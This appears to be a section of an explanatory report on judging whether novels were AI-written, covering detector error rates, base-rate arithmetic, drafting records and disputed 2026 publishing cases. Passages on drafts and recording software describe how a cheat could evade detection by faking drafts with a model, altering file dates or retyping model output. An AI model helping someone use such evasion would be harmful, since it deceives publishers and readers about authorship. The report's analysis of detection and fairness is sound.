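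### Writers who learned English as a second language

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, but made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Most of the detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more predictable sentences. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to about 12 per cent.

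Newer detectors seem to have this problem much less. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Desai and colleagues used collections that include 657 essays by English learners, and Pangram flagged none of the human texts in English.

It would be wrong to cite the 61 per cent figure as a detector's error rate in 2026. But the newer results are for essays, and none of the studies gives a separate figure for Nigerian novelists. Many of these novelists have used English all their lives, and their English differs from both American English and a learner's. Low error rates in software also wouldn't answer Falade's wider claim of racial bias, which is about the people who suspected him.

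Detection software works less well in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 detected only 71 per cent of the non-English AI-generated texts. A German publisher should therefore test the English manuscript rather than a translation, which may also contain traces of the translator's software.

### From an error rate to a probability

The probability that a flagged book is AI-generated depends on the base rate, the share of AI-generated books among all the books the publisher checks, as well as on the false positive rate. A false positive rate of 1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a flagged book is 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

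Suppose a detector correctly flags 95 per cent of AI-generated manuscripts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written ones. A publisher runs it on 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of which are AI-generated. The detector flags 95 of the AI-generated manuscripts and 9 of the 900 human-written ones, so 95 of the 104 flagged manuscripts, or 91 per cent, are AI-generated.

If only 20 of 1,000 books are AI-generated, the detector flags 19 of them and about 10 of the 980 human ones. A flagged book now has a 66 per cent chance of being AI-generated, so about a third of the flagged authors are innocent. The detector's accuracy is unchanged, but the chance is lower because fewer of the books are AI-generated.

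The table repeats this calculation for other values, keeping the detection rate at 95 per cent. The 6 per cent column is close to what Isley and colleagues found in 2020 when they counted Pangram's "mixed" label.

| AI-generated books among those checked | 6% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 24% | 66% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 91% | 99% |
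| 1 in 5 | 80% | 96% | 99.6% |

If the rate for whole novels is as low as in the recent tests, the right-hand column is the most realistic for a plain "AI" label from the best detectors. Even in that column, about one in 20 flagged authors would be innocent if AI-generated books were rare.

A publisher that tests only books an editor already doubts should assume a higher base rate of AI writing, because a larger share of those books is presumably AI-generated. But if the editor and the software are both reacting to the same flat sentences, the software's result adds less evidence than it appears to.

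### A base rate from Amazon

The best available figures for novels come from *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Stony Brook University in New York. The team ran Pangram 3.3 on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. They chose the books at random within each genre, after leaving out titles with almost no sales. They split each novel into chapters, which Pangram split into passages, and then measured the share of passages with any label other than "human written".

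Pangram flagged no passages in 62.9 per cent of the novels, up to a quarter of the passages in 17.1 per cent, and more than a quarter in 20.0 per cent. This last group includes the 15.0 per cent of novels in which it flagged over half. None of the books included a statement on whether they contained AI text.

One in five is probably a poor base rate for novels that come through agents. Anyone can put a book on Amazon at almost no cost, and some authors in the study released dozens a year. An agent takes on few writers and may spend months with each, so authors who publish that quickly have little reason to wait for one. About three-fifths of the sample was romance of some kind, while mysteries, thrillers and crime novels made up 10.7 per cent. Among the 5 per cent of books with the best early sales, which are closer to what a large publisher wants, 10 per cent had substantial AI text, compared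 with 20 per cent of the whole sample.

There is also reason to think the rate among agented books isn't negligible. Novels with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about a fifth of sales by the second quarter of 2026, so an average over the whole period understates the present share. Some of their authors must also be sending books to agents. Nobody has published a measurement for agented submissions, and estimates of one in fifty and one in ten both seem defensible.

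The study's figures also depend on the detector that produced them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites other research in which more than half of Amazon's 2025 releases contained AI text, and warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how an author produced the text. A publisher could make its own estimate by running the same detector on novels that agents sent it in 2021 and in 2026, if the authors agreed. The 2021 results would show roughly how often the detector wrongly flags such books, and any increase in the share flagged in 2026 would suggest how many now contain AI text.

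### A hundred passages

A detector that checks a novel passage by passage has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a person wrote all 100 passages of a novel, and each has an independent 1 per cent risk of being falsely flagged as AI writing. The chance that no passage is flagged is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one false flag is about 63 per cent. If the risk per passage is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one false flag falls to about 10 per cent.

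One flagged passage in a long novel is therefore very weak evidence of AI writing, but many are harder to explain by chance. If each passage in a human-written book had an independent 1 per cent risk of being falsely flagged, only about one book in 300 would have five or more false flags among 100 passages.

But the passages of a novel aren't independent. The same person wrote them, usually with the same narrator, vocabulary and punctuation, and perhaps with the same human editor. If the detector mistakes something in that style for machine prose, it can wrongly flag half the book. In the most extreme case, it flags every passage of one human-written book in 100 and none in the other 99. The risk per passage is still 1 per cent, and the chance that a book gets any false flag is also 1 per cent, instead of the 63 per cent it would be if the passages were independent. But the author of the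 flagged book appears to have generated the entire novel.

Pangram labelled 1.4 per cent of the 2020 admissions essays "AI" or "mixed", and 6.3 per cent of applicants had at least one such essay among their five. If errors had been independent, the figure for applicants would have been about 6.8 per cent, so the errors were only slightly concentrated in particular applicants. The chapters of a novel have more in common than five essays on different questions, so errors would probably be more concentrated within a novel.

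In the Stony Brook study, almost 63 per cent of novels had no flagged passages. If each passage in a human-written novel had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, only 22 per cent of such novels with 150 passages would have none flagged. Either Pangram's error rate per passage is well below 1 per cent, or its errors are concentrated in a minority of books. The study can't show which, because nobody knows for certain whether people or AI wrote the novels.

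When a detector flags every segment of a text, the result can look stronger than it is. The blog post *Stylometric Summer?* (anotherpanacea, 2026) describes a Pangram report on Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", the disputed Commonwealth prize story. Pangram flagged all twelve segments with high confidence, but the segments share an author and a style, so the twelve results are not independent. Nazir was later cleared of misconduct, though this doesn't establish that the detector was wrong.

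### *Daggermouth*

The Stony Brook research also led to an accusation against H.M. Wolfe, whose self-published bestseller *Daggermouth* earned her a seven-figure, two-book deal with Simon & Schuster. In late July 2026, the week Falade's deal collapsed, the Atlantic published Will Oremus's article *Is This What Comes After AI Slop?*, which suggested that Wolfe had used AI. Holloway's *A Tale of Two Seven-Figure Deals* reports the claim from Chakrabarty's research that the book may be 60 per cent AI-generated. Wolfe denies using AI.

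The published paper names no authors or titles. If the 60 per cent figure uses the paper's measure, Pangram labelled 60 per cent of the passages something other than "human written". That would include passages labelled AI-assisted, so the figure doesn't mean that a model wrote 60 per cent of the words.

Bransford called the Atlantic's article "deeply irresponsible" because, he said, it relied on detectors that are often wrong, a study without peer review and a few stock sentences from the novel. His claim about accuracy is out of date for the best detectors, but his objection to using them against a named person is stronger. Holloway reports Jane Friedman's point that a main purpose of the research was to learn whether AI books dilute the market. Being wrong about 50 of 14,419 novels would hardly affect that research, but it would matter a great deal to the 50 authors.

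Scattered errors couldn't plausibly produce flags on 60 per cent of a novel. Either a model supplied or reworked much of the wording, or Pangram consistently misclassifies Wolfe's style, and the percentage doesn't show which. Running the same version of Pangram on fiction that Wolfe can show she wrote before ChatGPT would help to decide, because it would measure the error rate for her own prose.

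### The tests of Falade's manuscript

Falade's agents didn't run the book through an AI detector, although Arts Lounge NYC's *Artificial intelligence allegations a modern gatekeeping* (2026) reports that an editor at a meeting suggested it. The article is a commentary and states no source, and the other accounts don't mention the suggestion.

According to SmarterArticles, some industry publications said they had run the book through Pangram, in addition to the journalist's test that Falade describes. SmarterArticles gives no scores for these tests. It is also unclear whether the testers had the complete novel, and whether they had the version sent to publishers.

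A score would mean little unless the public also knew the name and version of the detector, the date and length of the file, the number of flagged passages and the label on each. Dash counts like those Falade described are not a substitute, because Pangram doesn't reach its result by counting dashes.

Testing Falade's older manuscripts could also show whether a detector mistakes his own prose for AI writing. No language model available in 2017 could have written a publishable chapter, so if the detector flags a manuscript that he can date to that year, its result for the new novel deserves little weight. If it clears several old manuscripts but flags most of the new novel, that would be much stronger evidence against him, though a change of style or an editor's work could also explain the difference.

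### Permission to upload an unpublished book

Agents send manuscripts to editors in confidence. An editor who pastes one into a detector's website gives a copy to another company, which may store it and which the author may never have heard of. Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote the text also shares a copy, in this case with an AI developer, which many novelists would particularly dislike. Niumata objects that editors and journalists already test manuscripts without the author's knowledge or consent.

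Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) reports that the prize, which is for African short fiction, now requires a writer's consent before anyone scans a story for AI writing. According to techyes' *Ai writing granta commonwealth prize* (2026), the Commonwealth Foundation said during the dispute over its own prize that the prize "must operate on the principle of trust" until there was a reliable tool that could also deal with the problems of unpublished fiction.

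An agent can use the same form to ask about AI use and to request permission to test the manuscript with a detector. The form should name the detector and state whether the company that runs it keeps the text or trains on it. The author should receive the full report, including the flagged passages, because nobody can respond to a percentage alone. An author who refuses may be protecting an unpublished book, so a refusal isn't evidence of AI use.

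A publisher can avoid uploading the text by running a detector, such as ProseLens, on its own computers. In the test by Desai and colleagues, ProseLens wrongly flagged only 0.03 per cent of human texts, though it performs poorly on edited texts. The publisher should still ask the author first, because the author may object to the test itself.

A clean report is less useful when the author ran the test. An author who has used a model can keep changing the flagged sentences until the detector stops flagging them, and the report won't show how many attempts that took.

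## Checking drafts, notes and file data

When a detector flags a chapter, the publisher still doesn't know whether a model wrote it, polished it or had nothing to do with it. Earlier versions of the chapter may show which. They are part of the drafting record, which consists of the drafts, version histories, notes, messages and file data that show how a manuscript was written.

A record is most convincing if it predates any doubts about the book and someone other than the author holds a copy. The examiner, not the author, should choose which passages to trace and include any that a detector or an editor has flagged. Tracing five scenes from the first note to the final page is more useful than counting files.

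### Drafts and version histories

The imaginary crime novelist who filled in the questionnaire might hand over weekly drafts going back to 2024. The examiner compares chapter 9, where the brother has an alibi, with earlier versions in which he has none. Word can mark every difference between two files. A person writing a chapter usually changes a few sentences at a time and drops some material, such as a witness who disappears in the third draft. If 2,000 finished words first appear in one week's file and hardly change again, the examiner should ask how the author wrote them. There may be an innocent answer, because some people work out a scene in their heads and write it in one sitting.

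A cheat can fake drafts by giving a model the finished chapter and asking for a clumsier early version. Such drafts would probably be too tidy, each one a worse telling of the same scene, though a careful cheat could also ask for false starts. A cheat can also fake the file dates by changing the computer's clock before saving. An email sent to a friend at the time with the draft attached is much better evidence, because the mail company's servers dated it and the friend still has the attachment.

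A draft's age also matters. If a friend received a chapter in 2019, a chatbot didn't write any of its sentences that remain in the finished book, though it could have written anything the author added later. But many honest novelists have no old drafts, because they keep one file and overwrite it every day.

A version history can make up for that. Google Docs saves successive versions of a document with the time of each, and so does Word if the author keeps the file in Microsoft's online storage. The examiner can see whether a 1,500-word scene grew over three evenings or appeared all at once. Text that appears all at once usually came from somewhere else, possibly a chatbot, but possibly the author's phone, a dictation program or an older file.

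A cheat can defeat a check of the document's version history by typing out what the model wrote. At 40 words a minute, typing a 90,000-word novel takes 37.5 hours, or about one working week, which is little work for a two-million-dollar advance. The history would then show steady typing with few revisions, unless the typist faked those too. A history can also be missing for innocent reasons. Copying a book into a new document starts a new history, online services may merge or delete old versions, and a novelist who works offline may never have had one.

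### Notes, messages and file data

A notebook of plot plans is good evidence that the author planned the plot but poor evidence that they wrote the sentences, because a novelist can fill two notebooks by hand and then have a model write every chapter from them. Someone could also copy a chatbot's outline into a notebook, and handwriting has no time stamp. Whole scenes in longhand, with crossings-out that match later changes in the typescript, are far more persuasive than a list of characters. Writers who work only at a keyboard will have no handwritten plans or scenes.

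Messages are harder to invent, because the recipient has them too. If the novelist complained to a sister in March that the alibi wasn't working, and the draft changed that week, the two records support each other. The examiner should look at the message on the sister's phone, because a screenshot is easy to fake and an exported WhatsApp chat is a plain text file that anyone can edit. A message about struggling with chapter 9 shows only that the author was working on it, perhaps with a model's help. If the chapter is attached, the message also shows its wording on that date. A friend may lie out of loyalty, though, and some writers tell nobody about a novel until they have finished it.

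File data, also called metadata, is information a program stores about a document. A Word file normally records who created it and when, who last saved it, how many times it was saved, and how many minutes it was open for editing. Word can also attach a random number to the text added in each working session, so a specialist may be able to tell whether a chapter was added in one session or forty.

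File data is easy to misread. The recorded editing time keeps rising if the author leaves the document open during dinner. If the author pastes a finished 90,000-word novel into a new file to make a clean copy for an agent, that file may show only ten minutes of editing. Converting a manuscript from another program can erase the session numbers. Free software can change most of the visible fields, so file data supplied by the author is weak evidence by itself, and more useful when it matches copies that other people hold.

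File data can also point to AI. A chatbot that produces a Word document may build it with a software library whose name then appears in the file's author field. The name would show that the text passed through a chatbot, but not whether the author asked it to write the chapter or only to format it.

### Chat logs and interviews

Logs of conversations with a model are the most direct evidence of AI use, and the examiner can search them for sentences that also appear in the book. They are much weaker evidence that an author did not use AI. The author may have deleted conversations or opened a second account, and an author who never used a chatbot has no log to show.

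No outside company has a log of the research Falade describes, but programs that run a model on the user's own computer often save conversations there. His questions about dissolving bodies may therefore survive. An examiner could compare any saved conversations with the chapters on the same subject, where an answer from the model is most likely to have ended up in the text. Only Falade would have had control of the files, so a log with no matching passages would help him less than one from an outside company.

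An interview works best when the interviewer has the drafts and can ask about them. An author is less likely to have rehearsed an answer to "Why does the landlady find the body in the March draft, and the detective in the April one?" than to "Where do you get your ideas?" Good answers show that the author knows the book closely and remembers making it, but someone who spent months directing a model and correcting its prose might answer just as well.

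Bad answers are even less reliable as evidence. Writers forget why they moved a scene two years ago, and many choose a word because it sounds right and can't explain it further. Fear can also make it harder to remember, particularly if the interviewer is about to cancel their contract. Asking the author to write a new scene under supervision has the same problem, and it tests whether they can write, not whether they wrote the book.

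### What Falade has offered

Falade says he has time-stamped drafts, notes, WhatsApp messages and metadata that support his authorship. On the night of the withdrawal, he offered only the metadata. None of this material appears to be public, and no account of the affair reports that anyone independent has examined it.

It is also unclear how much of this material his agents saw before they withdrew the book. They may have asked for drafts and found a gap, or they may have relied on what he told them.

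The WhatsApp messages could be the best of the four if he sent people chapters as he wrote them, because those people would have their own copies. If he only mentioned the book, the messages would show little more than when he was working on it. The drafts would need the kind of comparison described above, and the notes would mostly help show that the plot is his. The metadata he mentioned first is probably the weakest, because he has controlled the files throughout.

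If the records are what Falade says they are, he can't lose much by letting a neutral person look at them. But he may have reasons to hold them back. He has hired a lawyer, he may still hope to sell the unpublished novel, and his phone presumably contains a lot besides messages about it. Until someone examines the material, it shouldn't count for or against him.

### Eleven drafts of *Wild Horse Country*

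The agent Sara O'Keefe was selling Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, in several countries. O'Connor Mertens had already given her a drafting record when O'Keefe stopped representing her.

In the letter that Schmidt reposted from Sneider's newsletter, O'Keefe wrote that Mertens had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She had also run parts of the novel through two detectors, from Grammarly and Winston, and both classified them as human-written. Then a British publisher contacted her with a Pangram Pro result that indicated AI-generated text. O'Keefe wrote that she had heard of the concerns at nine that morning. By the time she sent the letter, she had consulted the agency's two managing directors, dropped her client, suspended all deals for the book and promised to unwind those already agreed.

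Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) lists offers from Holland and Italy and a two-book pre-empt by the German publisher Ullstein. A pre-empt is an offer good enough to take a book off the market before an auction. One of Sneider's sources told him the American rights were about to sell for "a ton" of money.

Mertens said in a public denial, reported by The Bookseller, that her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the novel herself. She is taking legal advice, according to Entangled Text.

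The three detectors may have disagreed partly because they were run on different pages. O'Keefe tested only portions, and she didn't specify in her letter what the publisher tested. She also gave no score, so outsiders can't tell whether Pangram flagged the whole book or a few passages.

O'Keefe didn't say whether anyone had compared the drafts with one another. She wrote that Pangram's results "contradict" her client's account, and she seems to have given them more weight than the eleven drafts. That could be right if the drafts show only small corrections to text already finished in the first draft, but it would be a bad mistake if they show Mertens building the flagged passages sentence by sentence.

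Comparing drafts carefully can be much more effective than counting files. In the earlier example of 1,000 manuscripts, the detector flagged 95 that were AI-generated and 9 that people had written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the publisher asks all 104 authors for drafts, and that 80 per cent of those who wrote their own books, about 7 people, can supply them. If the publisher only counts files, half of those who submitted AI-generated books, about 48 people, might also pass. An author who passed would then still have an 87 per cent chance of having submitted an AI-generated book. If the publisher compares the drafts carefully and only 8 per cent of those who submitted AI-generated books pass, about 8 people, that chance falls to roughly one in two.

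Nobody knows the real percentages, and they would differ between authors. But a careful comparison of the drafts could have changed the odds considerably. An examiner could have traced the passages Pangram flagged through the eleven drafts in a day or two, though O'Keefe's letter suggests there was very little time for this between the publisher's message and the decision.

### Thélyson Orélien and the AI tags

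The novel whose German edition Rowohlt cancelled, by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, had got much further through publication than Falade's or Mertens's. *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") follows a teacher who flees gang violence in Haiti and eventually reaches Canada. Les Éditions du Boréal published it in Quebec in March 2026, followed by Grasset in France. It won the Prix du Roman Fnac, a major French prize, and was a finalist for the Goncourt and Renaudot prizes.

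In September an anonymous X account called Balance ton Claude, roughly "Rat on your Claude", said it had run several passages from Orélien's novel through Pangram and got "100 per cent AI" each time. *I didn't use AI to write my novel* (Nwafor, 2026) reports that Orélien told the newspaper Libération the images, repetitions and rhythms came from Haitian and Caribbean tradition and were his own. He said he was compiling a dossier with both publishers to prove it. Grasset called the allegations "atrociously injurious", but the Goncourt dropped the book and Boréal suspended its promotion.

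On 13 October Orélien said that no sentence in the novel was written by a machine. He said he had begun it in 2017 and delivered a first draft in 2019. He also admitted to plagiarism earlier in his career. Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026) dates it to a short story of 2012 and an opinion piece of 2013. Those admissions are a reason to check his word but, as he pointed out, they aren't evidence that he used AI in a novel.

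The next day Boréal announced that it would keep the book on sale. *Utilisation de l'IA* (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026) quotes the publisher's view that it need not demand proof from its authors and should support them. But Boréal also acknowledged that it had only Orélien's word for the manuscript's history before it arrived on 12 September 2025. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years by then, so the publisher's own files began too late to rule out AI.

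A copy of the 2019 draft could have disproved much of the accusation. If Orélien sent it to someone, that person may still have it in an email account, with a date Orélien can't alter. If the passages that Pangram flagged were already in that draft, the detector was wrong about them. The news reports don't name a recipient or mention that a copy has been found.

A week later Boréal changed its mind. Il Post's *L'editore di Thélyson Orélien, scrittore al centro di un discusso caso sull'AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the publisher's statement of 21 October. Work on the dossier had not resolved the matter, and Orélien had told Boréal that he would supply nothing more. Boréal therefore commissioned an outside analysis of the novel's working versions, and the analysis found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some documents. Boréal concluded that Orélien had used AI in the writing process,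 although he had assured it several times that he never had. It said it would not reprint the novel or publish anything else by him.

Boréal added that it could not establish how much Orélien had used AI, or in what way. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), the publisher said there might never be a definitive answer. Some of the coverage left out this uncertainty. Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026) summarised the statement as an admission that AI "was indeed used to write" the book, and a headline in the German newspaper taz called it an AI-written novel. Legouge (2026) was more careful in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*, and described the traces as an important new element that did not yet show precisely what the AI had done.

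How serious the tags are depends on which program left them, in which files, and on what dates, but the reports don't give these details. A tag in a draft of a single chapter, dated before Boréal received the book, would be more worrying than one in a file that someone made afterwards to correct the spelling. If the sentences around a tag also appear in the previous version without one, the AI probably didn't write them.

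Il Post reports that Orélien had already acknowledged using chatbots for some research. That could explain a tag in a file of notes, but it would be a poor explanation for one in a draft unless he had pasted something in. The tags contradict his assurance that he never used AI at all, if Boréal has reported it accurately, but they don't by themselves contradict his claim that a machine created none of the sentences. Orélien did not respond to the Canadian Press's request for comment, according to *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026). On 22 October, ntv's *Verlag trennt sich von Autor Thélyson Orélien* (2026) still described him as disputing the accusation.

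Rowohlt had planned to publish the German translation, *Es war das oder sterben*, in spring 2027. It stood by the book for some time (Knipphals, 2026, *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen*), then announced on 13 November that it would not publish it. According to Entangled Text's summary, Rowohlt objected that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship. A publisher can object to concealment without knowing how many sentences a model wrote, but it still needs to be confident that the author concealed something. The public evidence for that is Boréal's account of an analysis that no outsider has been able to check.

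Boréal examined files, which O'Keefe is not known to have done. But Boréal was also a party to the dispute, had a reputation to protect, and had defended Orélien a week earlier. Publishing the analyst's name and method, with the relevant tags, would let other specialists judge the finding without seeing the unpublished drafts.

### Certificates and recording software

The Authors Guild runs a certification scheme called Human Authored. An author declares that a person wrote the text of a book, apart from minor uses of AI such as spelling and grammar checks, and may then display the Guild's mark on the book. The mark is a trademark, so the Guild can act against anyone who misuses it. But the Guild relies on the author's declaration and doesn't inspect drafts before letting the author use the mark.

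Falade, Mertens and Orélien all deny that a model wrote their prose, so any of them could have signed such a declaration. The mark is useful to readers who want to support human writers, and if a declaration is false, the Guild and the public can hold the author to a definite statement. But the mark relies on the author's word, so it gives no new evidence to a publisher that already doubts that word.

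Software that records a book as the author writes it provides more information. Grammarly's Authorship tool, for example, labels text as typed, pasted or AI-generated, and can replay the writing. Other programs replay the version history of a Google document. An editor could watch the novelist write a scene, delete half of it and try again.

The software has the same limits as any version history. It can't detect text that someone reads off another screen and types in, and a recording that starts with the third draft doesn't show how the first two were written. If an author dictates or moves between devices, the report may show much of the text as pasted. Some authors will also dislike having every abandoned sentence stored on a company's servers, and a publisher shouldn't treat that as suspicious. A contract that made recording compulsory would mostly burden honest writers, since a dishonest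 one could spend a week retyping AI text.

The tool makes more sense for an author who chooses to use it, switches it on at the start and keeps the recording private unless a dispute arises. First-time novelists have the most to gain because they have no earlier books to show an editor.

### What to keep while writing

This ranking starts with the records that are hardest to fake and easiest to keep. A novelist who keeps only the first two will be in a better position than most.

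1. Copies in someone else's hands. Email the whole manuscript to a friend, or to an agent if there is one, about once a month and at the end of every draft. It takes a minute, and neither the date nor the text is then under the author's control.
2. One continuous version history. Write in a program that saves successive versions, stay in the same document for as long as possible, and check now and then that the old versions are still there.
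3. A separate file for each draft, along with the scenes that didn't survive. Dead ends are tedious to invent, so they help to show that a draft is real.
4. Every conversation with an AI program about the book, including one that runs on the author's own computer. Note which chapter each conversation concerned. These logs can't prove that there were no others, but they can support a claim that the use was light.
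5. Marked-up copies from editors and early readers, with the emails that delivered them. If one of these people used AI, the copies will show which changes were theirs.
6. Messages about the work, left in place on the phone. An exported copy is a useful backup but weaker evidence.
7. Notebooks and research, with a date on each page. They support the plot and the facts more than the prose.
8. The original files, without conversion or tidying. Their metadata can confirm the other records, but it won't persuade many people by itself.

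## Whether suspicion falls unevenly on Black and African writers

In the statement to the Guardian that Katsha quotes, Falade complains of racial bias. He says that three Black authors won major publishing deals in 2026 and that all three deals were later cancelled or disrupted over suspicions about AI, while popular white writers who talk openly about using AI are "still doing fine". He concludes that when a Black writer's work attracts attention, people assume it "could not possibly be their own".

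### The three deals

Falade named neither of the other authors. Katsha suggests he meant Mia Ballard and H.M. Wolfe, under a heading about Black writers, but doesn't state the race of either. If Falade meant them, two of the three authors lost a deal. Falade's agents withdrew his book, and Hachette cancelled the American edition of Ballard's. Simon & Schuster has stood by Wolfe, who wrote *Daggermouth*, and she kept her deal. The dispute still disrupted her year, since she had to answer the Atlantic through a lawyer.

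Falade also didn't say how many Black authors won major deals in 2026 without anyone doubting them. Trouble with three deals would be alarming if Black authors had won only four that year, but if they had won 60, it would mean little without the equivalent figure for white authors.

Hirsch (2026) claims more broadly in *Protect Writers* that there were six scandals in eight months and that "all of those accused were Black or brown". That would be unlikely to happen by chance. If, hypothetically, writers of colour produced a fifth of prominent new fiction and accusations fell at random, the chance of all six falling on writers of colour would be one in 15,625.

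But the result depends on which cases are counted. Seven writers faced public suspicion in 2026: Ballard, Wolfe, Falade, Thélyson Orélien, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, and the prizewinners Jamir Nazir and Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. A list of six therefore omits at least one of them. Mertens is the obvious person to check, because she lost her agent and several deals. The letter and commentary that Schmidt reposted describe her as born and raised in Canada but don't give her race. Kundizeza's case is less surprising because he won a prize for African writing, so any winner accused would have been African.

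### Writers who use AI openly

Falade named no white writers either. The best-known case since then is Philippe Jaenada's. He won the Prix Goncourt in November 2026 and admitted the next day that he had used ChatGPT. Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026) reports that he did it to "play with" the reader. *Philippe Jaenada dévoile les trois usages de ChatGPT dans son Goncourt* (Schwartz, 2026) lists three uses: a hidden sentence, a chatbot answer that Jaenada mocks, and some technical help. Jaenada denied heavy use and was still defending the book with good humour three days later, according to Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026).

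Jaenada's case supports Falade's claim that some writers can admit to using AI and do fine, although these reports don't state Jaenada's race. Falade says he used AI only for research, which would be less than Jaenada used it. But other writers have been open about using AI and fared worse than Jaenada. Coral Hart, who generates novels in bulk, has received death threats, and Luke Stoffel says agents stop responding when he explains his methods. Both may have met more hostility because they used AI far more than Jaenada says he did.

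### Three kinds of unfairness

People who discuss bias in these cases often merge three claims: that accusers single out Black writers more often, that detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of English, and that publishers punish Black writers more severely on the same evidence. Any of these could be true without the others, and testing each requires different data.

| Claim | What to count | What would support it |
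|---|---|---|
| Accusers choose Black writers more often | Every book that people checked, including those they cleared, by the author's race | Checks on a larger share of Black authors' books, among books with similar sales and publicity |
| Detectors err more on some kinds of English | False positives on fiction written before ChatGPT, by variety of English | A higher rate for Nigerian fiction, for example, than for American fiction of the same genre |
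| Publishers and prizes punish Black writers more | Outcomes in cases with similar evidence | More cancellations for Black authors with the same detector result and the same quality of drafts |

The most important missing figure is the number of books checked and cleared. Suppose Black authors as a group publish 1,000 novels and white authors publish another 1,000, all written without AI, and a detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of each group's books. If suspicious readers test 800 of the Black authors' novels and 100 of the white authors', they will on average make four false accusations against Black authors and 0.5 against white authors. The detector is equally accurate for both groups, so the whole difference comes from whose books are tested.

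The same totals could also come from biased software. If readers tested all 2,000 novels, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of the Black authors' books but 0.05 per cent of the white authors', the result would again be four and a half. Someone who counts only the accusations therefore can't tell whether to change the software or the habits of the people using it.

Fame complicates the comparison. The Stony Brook study of self-published novels flagged more than a quarter of the text in about 2,900 books, but the one that became a public scandal was a bestseller with a seven-figure deal. Falade's book was also famous before most people knew it was under suspicion. A fair test would compare him with white first-time novelists who had sold books for similar sums.

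Publishers could collect this information by logging every manuscript they check, the reason for the check and the result, and asking authors separately and in confidence about their race. The log would need to include cleared books, which are missing from newspaper coverage because hardly anyone announces that a detector found nothing.

KERA reports that an editor accused Falade of using AI for portions of the book. The editor probably knew that he was Nigerian, because an agent normally tells editors something about the author. It is impossible to judge whether this made a difference without knowing what the editor thought of similar passages by other authors.

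### The language barrier

If Minotaur and other bidders attributed the oddities in Falade's prose to a language barrier, as Jeff Sneider had heard, his background delayed suspicion. Editors may have let a strange metaphor pass because the writer came from Lagos, when they would have questioned it from a writer in Ohio.

That is still a kind of prejudice, because it assumes that a Nigerian's English will be faulty. English is Nigeria's official language, and Falade was writing a doctorate in Texas. The novel's hero, Femi Johnson, is a man from Lagos who moves to Houston (Arts Lounge NYC, 2026), so some of the prose may be deliberately Nigerian. In Nigerian English, "I'm coming" can mean "I'll be back soon". An American editor could take a line like that for a mistake, though it would seem normal to a Nigerian reader.

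Falade says that a Black writer's success makes people suspicious, but according to this rumour, editors were lenient at first because he was foreign. Both could be true if editors excused the odd phrasing as foreign until someone mentioned AI, and then took the same sentences as signs of AI writing. A publisher could avoid both mistakes by asking a crime editor in Lagos which of the doubtful passages are ordinary Nigerian usage.

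### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize has five regional winners each year, from Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, the Pacific, and Canada and Europe. The British magazine Granta had published their stories since 2012. On 12 May 2026 it published the new winning stories, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) describes it as a story about a man who lusts after another woman, tries to kill his wife and fails.

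On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, wrote on Bluesky that a "100% AI generated story" seemed to have won the Caribbean prize. Others pointed to the story's dashes and "not this, but that" sentences as signs of AI writing. According to Global Voices, Granta put the story through the chatbot Claude and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Sigrid Rausing of Granta said the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism", but that perhaps nobody would ever know.

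The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, stood by its judges and a principle of trust. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said it was "deeply concerned by the tone" of the discussion and disappointed that people were also questioning earlier winners. One of the judges also came under suspicion. Wired reported that Pangram had classified the Jamaican judge Sharma Taylor's written praise of Nazir's story as "AI-assisted".

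Nazir denied the accusation. He wrote on LinkedIn that detectors produce false positives on polished prose. He told the Observer that chronic illness prevents him from typing for long, so he dictates his work and does very little editing on a keyboard. Dictation could explain why text appears in large blocks, but it would explain the style only if he also speaks that way. The misconduct allegation later failed.

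Some of the harshest critics were Caribbean writers. Kevin Jared Hosein of Trinidad, a former regional winner, said that none of Nazir's metaphors served the characters or the narrative. He also pointed out that Nazir had admitted altering his headshot with AI, and asked why someone who did that would stop there. The headshot is weak evidence that Nazir used AI to write the story, since plenty of people retouch photographs and write their own stories. Marlon James, the Jamaican winner of the Booker Prize, set the question of AI aside and mocked the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Their criticism doesn't easily fit the view that outsiders doubt Caribbean writers because they underestimate them.

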